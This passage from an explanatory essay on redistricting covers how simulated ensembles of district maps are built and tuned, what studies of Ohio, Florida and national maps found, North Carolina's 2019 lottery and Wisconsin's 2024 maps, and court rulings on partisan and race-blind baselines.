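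Schutzman attributes the difference to where the cities are. Pennsylvania's Democrats are concentrated in far corners of the state, around Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and Scranton, with a large Republican area between them. North Carolina's cities are smaller and nearer the middle, so compact districts can easily combine urban and rural voters. The most symmetrical plan for Pennsylvania extended five districts into the Philadelphia area and divided Pittsburgh among four. In both states, accepting slightly less symmetry allowed much more compact districts. The scores come from a single US Senate election in each state, so the exact figures would probably change with another year's votes.

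Schutzman's program had to use election results to find the symmetrical plans, so a state that adopted one would give up a party-blind procedure to get a more equal effect, a tradeoff the scores don't measure. A developer who wants to remove a model's accidental lean faces the same tradeoff, because the developer has to measure the politics of the model's answers and train against what those measurements show.

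### Geography and deliberate drawing in the national totals

Chen and Rodden's averages describe the maps their two programs tend to produce, which may not be typical of all legal maps. Merging random neighbours makes some plans much more likely than others, and the method provides no way to calculate how much more likely. Their programs also ignored county lines and the Voting Rights Act, a federal law that can require districts in which minority voters are able to elect the candidates they prefer. The votes all came from one election, in 2000. These are serious objections to treating 61.2% as Florida's true baseline, but they give no particular reason to expect a better method to reverse the lean.

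Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2022) dealt with most of these problems in *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition*. They used 5,000 simulated plans for each of the 44 states with more than one congressional district. A newer algorithm, designed to give a representative sample of the plans each state's rules allow, generated them. To predict who would win each district, they averaged the 2016 and 2020 presidential votes and modelled a range of national and local swings around that average.

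Compared with the simulated plans, the maps that states enacted after the 2020 census gave Republicans 8.6 extra seats in some states and Democrats 6.2 extra seats in others. The net Republican gain was about 2.3 of 435 seats. In a tied national election, Democrats would win about 210 seats. To win half the House, they would need 51.1% of the two-party vote under the enacted maps and 50.9% under the simulated ones, so most of their disadvantage would have remained even if no state had gerrymandered.

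Deliberate drawing still greatly reduced competition. In the enacted maps, 34 districts were close to evenly divided, compared with 50 in the simulations. A party that gained one percentage point of the national vote could expect 7.8 more seats under the enacted maps and 9.2 under the simulated ones. The partisan effects also cancel only at the national level, so Democratic gains in Illinois do not restore the representation that Democrats lost in Texas.

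Kenny and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation: their comparison can't isolate the partisan effects of a state's own rules, because the simulated plans follow those rules and so include their effects in the baseline. Ohio, for example, restricts the splitting of its large cities, much like the rule that kept the city in one district in the ten-precinct state. When Kenny and colleagues reran the Ohio simulations without limits on splitting local boundaries and without constraints related to race, the enacted plan's estimated Republican advantage grew by a quarter of a seat. This change was in the expected direction but small compared with the variation among the simulated plans. In Alabama, the rules used in the simulations affected which party the enacted plan appeared to favor. It leaned slightly Republican against the main baseline and slightly Democratic against one that ignored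 race, although neither difference was statistically significant.

The baseline also changes over time as voters do. *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* (Jasny, Simko and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated plans for the 2010 and 2020 rounds of redistricting, assuming a tied national vote each time. The Republican advantage in the simulated plans fell from 14.3 seats to 9.8. Geography shifted towards Republicans in Midwestern states such as Michigan and Ohio and towards Democrats in Texas, California and Arizona. The net shift slightly favoured Democrats because they gained in competitive suburbs. Gerrymandering added about two Republican seats in 2010 and almost none in 2020. The paper also cites recent research suggesting that the Republicans' structural advantage may have disappeared, so its current size is less certain than its past size.

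Deliberate drawing became much more important in 2025 and 2026, when several states redrew their maps mid-decade. PBS's *Republicans won the redistricting battle* reported that Republicans thought new maps in eight states could win them as many as 16 more seats, while Democrats hoped for up to six from California and Utah. *Some votes are more equal than others* (Schoof, 2026) compared the maps in use on election day, 3 November 2026, with simulated plans from the same project that Kenny and colleagues had used. It found that deliberate drawing now gave Republicans 22 seats and Democrats 12, a net Republican gain of ten, and that Democrats needed 52.4% of the vote for a majority. Schoof's method is simpler than Kenny and colleagues' and the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in method alone can't explain a rise from about two net seats to ten.

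Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) points the same way without using simulated maps. It estimated in June that Democrats had to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 4.9 points to win the House, up from 3.1 before the redrawing began.

Schoof's estimate has two weaknesses. It relies on votes from 2016 and 2020, so it misses any movement of voters since then. The simulated plans also follow the Voting Rights Act as courts applied it before April 2026, when the Supreme Court's ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* made it easier for states to cite partisan goals in defense of maps that weaken Black voters' power. If a state removes a district with many minority voters after the ruling, Schoof's method counts the change as deliberate drawing. A baseline built on the new reading of the law would probably attribute less to the mapmakers, although the same voters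 would have lost the same district. *Weakening the Voting Rights Act reduces minority representation and electoral competition* supplies new sets of simulated plans for such a baseline.

The election was a rough test of the new maps. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, concluded that Republicans won fewer extra seats than they wanted but more than they would have won without the new maps. The redrawing helped them in Texas and Florida and may have backfired in North Carolina. Rodden, in *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?*, explains why redrawing can backfire. To break up a Democratic city district, Republicans have to move its voters into previously safe suburban districts, and some Republican incumbents worried openly about this.

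Ohio was one of the eight states where Republicans had hoped to gain seats, but a strong swing gave Democrats eight of its 15. That result alone could not show whether the map was fair, because a large enough swing can overcome a map's lean. *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (2026) compares the map and its two predecessors with ensembles of simulated maps, using a newer sampling algorithm whose independent runs agreed well.

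## How an ensemble is built and how its settings move the baseline

The Ohio comparison depends on how well its simulated maps represent what a mapmaker with no partisan aim might have drawn. The method requires "reasonable" plans sampled from an explicit probability distribution, according to *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* (2026). Someone has to decide which plans are reasonable and how likely each should be, and those decisions can move the baseline even if no one involved has looked at voting data.

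### Recombination, step by step

A real state has too many legal plans to list, so most researchers take a random walk through them, called a Markov chain. Each step randomly changes the current plan, regardless of which plans came before it. The researchers treat the state as a network in which each precinct is a point and precincts that share a border are linked.

Early walks moved one precinct at a time. On a test grid of 10,000 squares, DeFord, Duchin and Solomon (2019), in *Recombination*, found that the outlines of the starting districts were still visible after a million such steps. Their alternative, called recombination or ReCom, redraws two whole districts at once:

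1. Pick two neighbouring districts at random, favouring pairs with a long shared border, and merge them.
2. Draw a random spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects every precinct in the merged area without forming a loop.
3. Look for a link that would divide the tree into two parts of nearly equal population. If there is none, draw another tree.
4. Cut that link, make the two parts the new districts, and start again.

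A tree has no loops, so cutting any link leaves exactly two connected pieces, and the new districts are always contiguous. DeFord and colleagues found that tens of thousands of steps gave stable results for a whole state. Running that many steps takes a laptop a few hours to a few days.

In the ten-precinct state, two neighbouring districts often form a square of four precincts with four links. A spanning tree keeps three of the links, so there are four possible trees, and each can be split into equal halves only by cutting its middle link. Two of the trees produce upright districts and the other two produce flat ones. The program is therefore equally likely to choose either arrangement, and repeating the step enough times in different parts of the state will take it through all eight plans.

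How often the algorithm visits each plan depends on how it picks the pair of districts to merge. The standard version picks a random link that crosses a district border and merges the districts on either side. In the long run it visits all eight plans equally often, and Blue averages 1.5 seats, as in the lottery. Another version is equally likely to pick any neighbouring pair of districts. It visits plans with more neighbouring pairs more often, and these tend to be the plans that split the city, so Blue's average rises to about 1.55 seats. The difference is small, but it comes from a programming choice that few people would recognise as a districting rule.

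### Why the choice of distribution is a policy

Nobody can do that calculation for ordinary recombination in a real state, because there is no known formula for its long-run distribution with three or more districts. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025), an ensemble study of New Hampshire, acknowledges that its target distribution is unknown. The target distribution was also unknown for Chen and Rodden's programs.

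Cannon, Duchin and colleagues (2022), in *Spanning Tree Methods for Sampling Graph Partitions*, fixed this by making recombination reversible, which means that in the long run the walk goes from one plan to another exactly as often as it goes back. To do this, their program rejects many of the plans it proposes, with carefully chosen probabilities. The chance of each plan is then proportional to the product of the numbers of spanning trees in its districts. Four precincts in a line have one spanning tree and four in a square have four, so a plan with two square districts is 16 times as likely as a plan with two straight ones. The distribution therefore favours compact districts. Sampling from it also takes a lot of computation. In a test on Pennsylvania, the reversible program accepted 443 of about a million proposals, while the ordinary one accepted about a quarter.

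Sequential Monte Carlo, which McCartan and Imai (2020), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Sampling Balanced and Compact Redistricting Plans*, adapted to districting, doesn't walk from plan to plan. It starts with many blank maps and uses a spanning tree to split one district off each. It then gives each partial map a weight, copies maps at random in proportion to their weights, and splits off the next district. The national ensembles that Kenny and colleagues used came from this kind of program. It aims to draw each plan with a probability π given by

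π ∝ e^(−J) × T^ρ

Here T is the product of the spanning-tree counts, and J is a penalty for anything the analyst wants to discourage, such as splitting counties. The exponent ρ controls how strongly the sample favours compact plans. With ρ = 1 and no penalties, this is the distribution that reversible recombination samples from. With ρ = 0 and no penalties, every plan with contiguous districts of roughly equal population is equally likely.

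A lottery that gave every contiguous, balanced plan in a real state an equal chance would produce almost nothing that a legislature would adopt, because there are far more ways to draw a ragged border than a smooth one. DeFord and colleagues point out that almost all connected plans are "snaky", with long tendrils. An analyst therefore has to prefer some plans to others, and mathematics doesn't determine how strongly. In *Generalized Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling for Redistricting Simulation* (2026), O'Sullivan, Imai and McCartan describe ρ = 1 as a computationally convenient default for the strength of this preference, but add that it "has no normative significance". They recommend checking the simulated plans with other measures of compactness when choosing a value. McCartan and Imai treat the choice of a target as a separate problem and leave it to the user.

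A state's own rules don't settle the matter either because, as Altman pointed out, the analyst still has to turn each one into a formula. There is no agreed formula for respecting counties or towns. Raz's claim that a baseline is a convention therefore holds here too, although this convention has the advantage of being written as a formula that an opponent can change and rerun.

### Comparing a plan with its ensemble

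To compare an enacted plan with the ensemble, the analyst takes the precinct votes from a past election, adds them up within the districts of each simulated plan and counts the seats each party would have won. The analyst does the same for the enacted plan and calculates what share of the simulated plans have a seat count at least as extreme. Every plan uses the same votes, so any difference in seats can come only from the district lines.

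The choice of election can matter more than most settings of the program. In Pennsylvania in 2016, Democrats won 49.6% of the two-party vote for president and 49.3% for US senator. Yet Cannon and colleagues found that the presidential votes gave Democrats over one more seat out of 18 than the Senate votes did. Many people had split their tickets, in both directions, and where they lived affected the result.

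Analysts usually deal with this by using several elections, and they then have to choose how to combine them. Dingus, Zhu and Gonatas (2022), in *Untangling the Dueling Expert Witnesses*, tried to reproduce expert testimony about Pennsylvania's maps and could confirm only some of it. They had the most trouble with an index that adds up the votes from all the elections before calculating anything, which gives extra weight to presidential years because more people vote in them. They recommend scoring each election separately and averaging the scores.

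### Checking that the sample is good enough

The early plans in a random walk resemble the map it starts from. Nobody has proved how many steps a real state needs before the resemblance disappears, so researchers usually start several walks from very different maps and check that the results agree. Cannon and colleagues tested this check on a grid of 49 squares divided into seven districts, which is small enough for a computer to list every plan. They started one walk from horizontal stripes and another from vertical stripes. The two walks began to agree with each other at about the same time as they began to agree with the full list, after roughly 500,000 accepted steps.

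Walks can agree with each other and still all miss a plan that none of them can reach. On a grid of 36 squares with 12 districts of exactly three squares, there is a plan that recombination can never enter or leave, because no two neighbouring districts can be merged and split in any other way. The problem disappears if districts may vary by one square. Most researchers expect it not to arise in real states, which have thousands of precincts and allow some variation in district population, but nobody has proved this.

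Consecutive plans in a walk also tend to be similar, so 20,000 of them contain less information than 20,000 independent plans would. In *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles*, Tapp, Proebsting and Ramsay (2025) estimate the effective sample size as n(1 − γ)/(1 + γ), where n is the number of saved plans and γ is the correlation between consecutive plans' scores. The formula assumes the correlation fades at a steady rate as plans get further apart.

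For Florida's 28 congressional districts, ordinary recombination had a γ of about 0.06 on the measure where γ was highest, which gives an effective size of about 20,000 × 0.94 / 1.06, or 17,700. Reversible recombination had a γ of about 0.98, which reduces the effective size to around 200, even though the researchers ran it for a billion steps and saved only every 50,000th plan. A sample of 200 is still enough to estimate an average. If the number of seats typically varies by one from plan to plan, the average has a standard error of about 0.07 seats. But a sample that small is a poor basis for estimating how rare an extreme plan is.

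### A test that doesn't need a full sample

*Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (Chikina, Frieze and Pegden, 2016) gives a way to test a plan without running the walk long enough for its starting point to stop mattering. The test starts at the enacted plan, takes a reversible walk of any fixed length, and ranks the enacted plan's score among all the scores along the way. If the enacted plan had been a random draw from the walk's long-run distribution, the probability that its score would rank among the most extreme fraction ε would be at most √(2ε). For example, a plan with the most extreme score out of two million has a p-value of at most 0.001.

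To prove this, let p be the probability that a randomly drawn plan is this extreme on a walk that starts from it. Consider a plan somewhere in the middle of a walk. Because the walk is reversible, the part before that plan, read backwards, is a random walk starting from it, as is the part after it. The probability that the plan is extreme in both directions is at least p², so every position along the walk has at least that probability of holding a plan among the most extreme 2ε of the whole walk. Only a fraction 2ε of the positions can hold such a plan, so p² is at most 2ε and p is at most √(2ε).

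Chikina and colleagues applied the test to Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional plan, under several definitions of a valid map, and got p-values between about 0.00025 and 0.0000008. In one run of more than a trillion steps, no other map had Democratic vote shares that varied as much across districts as the 2011 plan's did. Even after that run, several districts seemed not to have left their original positions, so the sample would have been useless as an ordinary ensemble.

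The test avoids that problem but shows less. It can show that a plan is very unlikely to be a random draw from the chosen distribution, but not how many seats a typical plan would give each party. It also depends on the definition of a valid map as much as any other method. A plan could fail because the people who drew it had a legitimate goal that the analyst left out.

### What 315 ensembles showed about the settings

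Tapp and colleagues made the most systematic study of how much the settings matter. They studied the US House delegation and both houses of the state legislature in seven states (Florida, Illinois, Michigan, North Carolina, New York, Ohio and Wisconsin). For each of these 21 combinations, they built 15 ensembles of 20,000 plans, or 315 ensembles in all, changing one or two settings at a time. Five of each 15 used identical settings but different starting maps. These five agreed closely, so the larger differences between ensembles with different settings are unlikely to be due to chance.

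Changing the population tolerance made no noticeable difference to any score. The researchers tried allowing deviations from the ideal population of 0.5%, 1% and 1.5% for congressional districts, and 2.5%, 5% and 7.5% for state legislative districts. An analyst can therefore use a looser tolerance than the law allows without much worry, which helps because strict tolerances slow the program down.

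Protecting counties had a larger effect. The program builds each spanning tree by giving every link a random weight and choosing the tree with the lowest total weight, and the researchers added extra weight to links that cross a county line. The larger the extra weight, the fewer counties a plan splits. The table shows how much the average number of Democratic seats changed between no extra weight and the largest extra weight, for some of the largest shifts and for Ohio's congressional districts.

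| Chamber | Seats | Change in Democratic seats | Share of chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina House | 120 | +0.74 | 0.6% |
| Wisconsin Assembly | 99 | +0.69 | 0.7% |
| Florida, US House | 28 | +0.55 | 2.0% |
| Illinois House | 118 | −0.35 | 0.3% |
| Wisconsin, US House | 8 | −0.34 | 4.3% |
| Ohio, US House | 15 | 0.00 | 0.0% |

The largest shift, 0.74 seats, is well under 1% of North Carolina's chamber. The shift in Wisconsin's congressional seats is less than half as large, but it is about 4% of the delegation. The same rule helped Democrats in Wisconsin's Assembly and hurt them in its congressional districts, even though the voters and counties were the same. Averaged over all 21 combinations, the rule gave Democrats a tenth of a seat.

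Tapp and colleagues suggest why the direction is hard to predict. As districts become more compact, a minority party may first gain seats, because some districts begin to coincide with its strongholds, and then lose them as the strongholds become packed. Where a state falls in this progression depends on its geography and the size of its districts. Nobody could say in advance whether a rule protecting counties would favor Democrats or Republicans, but a party could use a computer to find out for its own state in an afternoon.

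Other results moved more than the seat totals did. The highest surcharge reduced the number of competitive districts in Wisconsin's Assembly by nearly three, and it slightly raised the average winning margin across most states and chambers. Someone who cares about close elections would therefore find this setting less neutral than would someone who only counts seats.

Shifts of this size could change the result when the enacted plan is already near the edge of the baseline, as Alabama's seemed to be when Kenny and colleagues reran their simulations under different rules. They would not make a blatant gerrymander look like an ordinary plan, or the reverse.

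### Ohio's three plans

Ohio adopted congressional plans in 2021, 2022 and 2025, the last by a unanimous vote of its redistricting commission. Gregory Herschlag, Jonathan Mattingly and Franklin Zhou of Duke University test all three in *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio*. They openly describe their distribution over possible plans as "a nonpartisan redistricting policy". It gives each plan a weight, so one plan can be ten times as favourable as another. The mapmakers had never said what their own policy was, which made the plans harder to test.

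The Duke team inferred it from the maps. They first built an ensemble that followed only Ohio's explicit rules, which limit how often a plan may split counties and large cities. Every plan in it split at least ten cities and villages, while the enacted plans split eight at most. The mapmakers had evidently been trying to keep towns together, and an ensemble that ignored this would have confused a difference in policy with a partisan advantage. The team therefore built three more:

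- one matched to the 2025 plan's treatment of cities and villages;
- one matched to the 2021 and 2022 plans, which also took some care over townships;
- one that protected all of these places more strongly than any enacted plan did.

Ohio's rules are strict enough to make some samplers unreliable. When the team tried a version of recombination that enforced every rule at each step, four separate runs kept producing different results. They switched to the method described in *A Cycle Walk for Sampling Measures on Spanning Forests for Redistricting* (2025), which mixes large and small changes. They also treated the county rules as preferences during the walk, then discarded any plan that broke them. For the ensemble matched to 2025, fewer than 1% of the plans they checked passed, but they still collected 20,000, and the results of four independent runs matched closely.

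The table compares the enacted plans with this ensemble. To measure symmetry, the researchers shifted the votes as Schutzman did, but averaged over 31 statewide elections and considered only winning vote shares between 50% and 55%.

| | 2021 plan | 2022 plan | 2025 plan | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats on the 2018 vote for governor (47.9% Democratic) | 4 | 5 | 3 | Usually 5 to 8, most often 7 |
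| Democratic seats on the 2026 vote for US senator (52.6% Democratic) | 8 | 8 | 8 | Most often 8 |
| Simulated plans less symmetrical than this one, out of 20,000 | 383 | 16 | 4 | |

On the 2018 votes, Democrats win four fewer of the 15 seats under the 2025 plan than in the most common simulated result. That gap is far larger than any shift Tapp and colleagues produced by changing settings. The two most Democratic districts are more heavily Democratic than in at least 90% of simulated plans, which suggests packing. The next three contain a larger share of the state's Republican voters than in 99% of simulated plans in every election held before 2026, which suggests cracking.

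The plan performs quite differently when Democrats do well. On the 2026 votes for US senator, it gives them eight seats, the most common simulated result. On the votes for governor, which the Democrat won with 54.2%, it gives them ten, one more than the most common simulated result and about two more than a proportional share. Republicans had spread their voters thinly enough that a large swing flipped seats. The Duke team therefore attributed the Democrats' eight seats in November to a strong swing that overcame a Republican gerrymander. The evidence supports this reading, though the plan's lean depends on the Democratic vote share and can even reverse. The 2026 figures are partly estimates because 13 counties had published only countywide totals.

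These findings depended very little on the tuning, within the range the researchers tried. The enacted plans remained outliers on many measures against all three tuned ensembles. Protecting towns more strongly didn't systematically help either party, which fits the zero for Ohio's congressional districts in the earlier table. The third ensemble also contains maps that split fewer towns than the enacted plans, are about as compact and come closer to proportional results, so the need to keep towns whole and districts compact doesn't justify the enacted plans' less proportional results.

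All four ensembles nevertheless keep Cleveland, Cincinnati, Akron, Dayton and Toledo whole, the last three partly because the enacted plans did. In the ten-precinct state, a rule of this kind reduced Blue's average by half a seat, and changing the protection for smaller towns doesn't test the effect of keeping these cities whole. That effect is probably modest in Ohio, since Kenny and colleagues found a change of only a quarter of a seat when they relaxed the state's rules. Inferring neutral criteria from maps under suspicion is also somewhat circular. If a mapmaker kept a town whole because it suited her party, an ensemble tuned to match will include that partisan choice in its neutral baseline. This would tend to make the enacted plans look more ordinary, so it is unlikely to explain why they look so extreme.

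The symmetry scores require more caution than the seat counts because common scores of this type can misidentify which party benefits, as DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues showed in *Implementing partisan symmetry* (2020). In Utah, where Republicans won about 70% of the vote, every possible plan with a Democratic seat counted as a major Republican gerrymander under two popular scores. Ohio is much more competitive, and the seat counts and the packing of voters there also support the finding.

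The Duke team also compared its ensemble with 104 plans that members of the public had submitted to the commission. Some were extreme, including one that would have given Republicans all 15 seats on the 2020 presidential vote and Democrats all 15 on the 2026 vote for governor. Many were also less compact than the simulated plans. Even so, when the researchers ranked each plan's districts by partisan lean, the median public plan was close to the ensemble at most ranks, so people with varied motives had arrived at roughly the same baseline as the party-blind program.

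### A normal plan and a fair one

That agreement makes the baseline more credible as a description of what Ohio's geography and rules usually produce, but it doesn't make the usual result fair. Even in the Duke ensemble, Democrats averaged a smaller share of seats than of votes on the 2018 figures, for the geographical reasons that Chen and Rodden found in Florida.

People who build ensembles are often careful not to treat the normal range as an ideal. Dingus and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Becker and others that sums up the proper use of the method as "Normal range, not ideal". Becker and others use height as an example. A six-foot-tall woman is unusual, and one might look for an explanation in her family or diet, but nobody thinks the median height is best. Cannon and colleagues likewise write that using ensembles does not commit anyone to the view that "neutral is fair".

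In their Pennsylvania example, the vote was almost tied, but party-blind plans left Democrats well short of nine of the 18 seats. A commission that thought each party should have nine might have to draw a map that is unusual compared with the ensemble, and an outlier test could flag that map just as it flags a gerrymander. Cannon and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show whether an unusual plan had a benign or self-serving purpose.

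## What courts and mapmakers have done with computer-drawn baselines

When a court strikes down a gerrymander, the ensemble used as evidence against it contains thousands of possible replacements. In 2019, North Carolina's legislature took its new districts from an ensemble that its opponents' expert witness had built to discredit the old ones.

### North Carolina's lottery

The expert was Jowei Chen, co-author of the Florida study. Common Cause had sued in state court on behalf of 22 voters, arguing that the legislature's districts violated the North Carolina constitution. Chen (2024) recounts in *How Does Partisan Gerrymandering Affect Voter Participation?* that his program drew thousands of maps under the non-partisan criteria the legislature had adopted in 2017, such as compactness and keeping towns and precincts whole. He testified that partisan aims had overridden those criteria in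 the enacted plan. The trial court agreed, and it accepted that geography couldn't explain the plan's Republican lean, because the simulated maps used the same geography.

On 3 September 2019 the court struck down 57 state House districts in 14 groups of counties, along with part of the Senate map. The three judges, one of them a Republican, were unanimous, according to Facing South's *When will North Carolina get fair election districts?* (2019). They gave the legislature two weeks to redraw the districts in public view and without considering party.

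Republican leaders decided to start from Chen's own maps. He had produced 2,000 for the trial, The Daily Tar Heel (2019) reported, half of them using only standard criteria. The House followed this procedure for each group of counties:

1. Legislative staff ranked the simulated maps by a combined score for compactness and for keeping towns and precincts whole.
2. They kept the five maps with the best scores.
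3. An official from the state lottery drew one of the five at random from a lottery machine, on a live stream.
4. Legislators joined the winning maps together and used the result as a base for further edits.

The court had allowed the edits to take account of incumbents, as House Speaker Moore's office pointed out in *Randomly selected map modeled by Democratic Party’s expert to consider incumbency*. David Lewis, who chaired the House redistricting committee, explained that without a lottery people could accuse legislators of picking whichever map helped Republicans. He told a colleague that, "as crazy as it sounds to use the Lottery", the purpose was to choose at random among the best of Chen's maps.

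The draw could change who won. Lenoir and Pitt counties share three House districts. The table shows the Republican vote share in each district under the five maps in the machine for those counties, based on ten statewide elections from 2010 to 2016.

| Map | Republican share in the three districts | Districts with a Republican majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8%, 50.8%, 53.5% | 2 |
| 2 | 43.5%, 47.9%, 53.5% | 1 |
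| 3 | 40.9%, 50.5%, 53.5% | 2 |
| 4 | 42.0%, 49.4%, 53.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 41.2%, 51.5%, 52.0% | 2 |

Republicans had roughly 48% of the vote across the two counties and would have won an average of 1.6 of the three seats. Elsewhere, it hardly mattered which map was drawn. Davidson, a suburb north of Charlotte, would have been in a fairly safe Republican district under all five of its maps.

The Princeton researcher Sam Wang thought the lottery distracted from the more important choice of which maps went into the machine. He questioned whether those maps were fair to begin with, writing in the Princeton Election Consortium's *All pain, whose gain?* that "a stacked deck can't produce a fair deal". His initial analysis of the Senate maps, which Facing South quoted, found that they still favoured Republicans on average. The lottery prevented anyone from choosing among the five finalists, but legislators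 had already chosen the score that produced them.

Even so, starting from the baseline gave the legislature a House map much less lopsided than its old gerrymander, though not necessarily one that favoured neither party. Chen counts a district as competitive if Republicans have between 45% and 55% of its vote. Among the 57 redrawn districts, competitive ones rose from 6 to 14, while safe Republican ones fell from 33 to 24 and safe Democratic ones rose from 18 to 19. These figures describe the map after the legislators' edits, so the editing did not undo the change.

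### Wisconsin's map with a partisan target

In Wisconsin, a team of lawyers and consultants also tried to remove the partisan lean. On 22 December 2023, the state's Supreme Court voted 4–3 to throw out both legislative maps because many districts included detached pieces of territory. The court invited the parties to propose replacements and said it would consider partisan impact when comparing them so that, as a politically neutral court, it would not end up favoring one party.

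Some critics argued that the state constitution gave the court no authority to do this. Nicholas Stephanopoulos, a Harvard law professor who represented some of the challengers, replied in WPR's *Wisconsin Supreme Court to consider partisan impact* that the constitution also did not mention the court's previous approach, which was to change the existing map as little as possible. In 2022 that approach had preserved a Republican gerrymander.

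Of the six maps proposed in January 2024, only one, the Wright map, came from an algorithm. Amunson, Becker and colleagues, who made it for the voters who proposed it, describe their method in *The Promise of Computational Redistricting* (2026). Their program used a version of recombination that redrew the state's 99 Assembly districts and 33 Senate districts together. It treated some requirements as fixed, including equal population, connected districts and a minimum level of compactness. Within those limits, it searched for maps that were more compact, split fewer counties and towns, and had less partisan impact. The search was not party-blind, because the program had to use election results to measure partisan impact.

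One Republican proposal was highly compact and kept counties and towns together well, yet by Amunson and colleagues' account it retained most of the old map's Republican bias. Its sponsors may have picked it for that reason, but it shows that a map can score well on the traditional criteria and still keep much of a gerrymander's effect, which may be why the team didn't rely on those criteria alone.

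The team also used an algorithm to number the Senate districts. Only even-numbered districts would vote in 2024, so the numbering affected how soon control of the chamber could change. Under the Wright map, whichever party won the most votes in 2024 would probably control both chambers. Under the map proposed by Democratic Governor Tony Evers, Republicans were almost certain to keep the Senate until at least January 2027.

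Republican legislators responded by passing Evers's map. Seventy-nine of the 86 Republicans in the legislature voted for it, but only two of the 45 Democrats did. One Republican senator compared the available maps to different ways of being killed: "We chose to be stabbed, so we can live to fight another day." Evers signed the bill on 19 February 2024, and the court never had to choose among the proposals.

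The case is good evidence that a credible alternative can change how politicians bargain, even if nobody adopts it. It is weaker evidence about whether a court would have imposed a map that an algorithm had optimised for low partisan impact. Amunson and colleagues have an obvious interest in praising their own work, so their warning against overrating it is more persuasive. They write that no algorithm can produce a single "neutral" map, because people still have to decide how to measure each criterion and how to weigh the criteria against each other.

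### *Rucho* and the state's own criteria

The challengers in both states used state courts. The US Supreme Court ended partisan gerrymandering claims in federal court in June 2019, when it ruled 5–4 in *Rucho v. Common Cause* that federal judges have no workable standard for deciding them.

Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that lower courts had already found a workable test for partisan gerrymandering. National Review quotes her describing a test that "takes as its baseline a State's own criteria of fairness". An expert would compare the enacted plan with an ensemble of simulated maps that followed the state's declared criteria but left out partisan advantage. In the North Carolina congressional case before the Court, an expert had drawn 3,000 such maps, and the enacted plan was worse for Democrats than every one of them. Kagan thought this method kept judges from imposing their own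 ideas of fairness, because the state supplied the criteria and the test did not require seats in proportion to votes. The simulated maps included any advantage that geography gave a party.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, called a baseline built from the state's criteria "indeterminate and arbitrary", in the words of the official summary on FindLaw. He argued that different criteria could move the middle of the ensemble, so the same plan might be lawful or unlawful depending on what its mapmakers said they had wanted. He also objected that the test did not settle how much partisanship was too much.

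Roberts was right that the criteria matter, but he overstated how much they matter in extreme cases. The settings that Tapp and colleagues varied usually changed the average by less than one seat. Stricter protection of counties is unlikely to make a plan ordinary if it is more extreme than all 3,000 simulated maps. His second objection is harder to answer, because an ensemble can show how unusual a plan is but can't determine how much deviation the law allows.

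### The dispute over race-blind baselines

Claims about race could still go to federal court. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids electoral arrangements that give members of a racial group less opportunity than other voters to elect the representatives they want. From 1986, courts applied a test from *Thornburg v. Gingles*. Challengers had to show that a minority was large and compact enough to be the majority in a reasonably drawn district, that its members tended to vote together, and that the white majority usually voted as a bloc to defeat the minority's preferred candidates. The court then considered wider circumstances, such as the state's history of discrimination.

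The test does not specify how many districts a minority would have under a fair map. Jowei Chen and Nicholas Stephanopoulos studied what would happen if courts took that number from an ensemble of maps drawn without racial data in *The Race-Blind Future of Voting Rights* (2021). They found that in most of the states they studied, race-blind maps usually had fewer districts where minority voters could elect their preferred candidates than the enacted maps did. A court that adopted this baseline would therefore allow many states to eliminate such districts.

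Moon Duchin and Douglas Spencer replied the same year in *Models, Race, and the Law*, arguing that the number of opportunity districts Chen and Stephanopoulos's method finds depends heavily on the analyst's modelling choices. An unstable count can't support a legal threshold. They also rejected the assumption that a process which ignores race is neutral between racial groups. A thinly spread racial minority can fare as Republicans do in Massachusetts, and may not form a majority in any district unless somebody draws one with that minority in mind.

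Better methods, such as checking several elections and reporting how much the result varies among them, might resolve the technical objection. The other objection would remain, because it concerns what the law should compare a map with.

Black residents of Alabama challenged the state's congressional map, which had one district with a Black majority, on the ground that the state could reasonably draw two. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), Alabama asked for the map to be judged against a "race-neutral benchmark", which the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) described as the centrepiece of the state's argument. Experts would generate a very large set of maps without considering race, and the challenge would fail if Alabama's plan had as many majority-minority districts as the average or median map in the set.

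The U.S. Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four. Roberts wrote that Section 2 depends on discriminatory effects, and that courts must look at all the circumstances instead of focusing on a single comparison. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas asked a question he took from an appeals court judge: "Diluted relative to what benchmark?" The question is fair, because saying that a map dilutes a group's votes means comparing it with some other map. The majority answered by comparing the enacted map with reasonable alternatives and then using judgment, which is less precise than a median but closer to what Congress wrote.

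The following year the Court found a different fault with an ensemble in *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP*, where challengers claimed that South Carolina had sorted voters by race when it drew one of its congressional districts. The political scientist Kosuke Imai had generated 20,000 maps without racial data, and the challengers argued that the enacted map's differences from them proved the claim. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) gave his report no weight because he had not tried to separate race from politics. Legislators said they had wanted to help Republicans, and that goal, which the ensemble left out, could have explained the differences.

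That reasoning is statistically sound. When race and party overlap heavily, a map drawn for party advantage and one drawn to weaken Black voters can look alike, and an ensemble drawn without regard to either can't distinguish them. But *Alexander* also changed what counted as a good baseline. Kagan had proposed leaving partisan advantage out so that a court could detect it, and the Court now treated that omission as a defect.

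### How *Callais* defines opportunity

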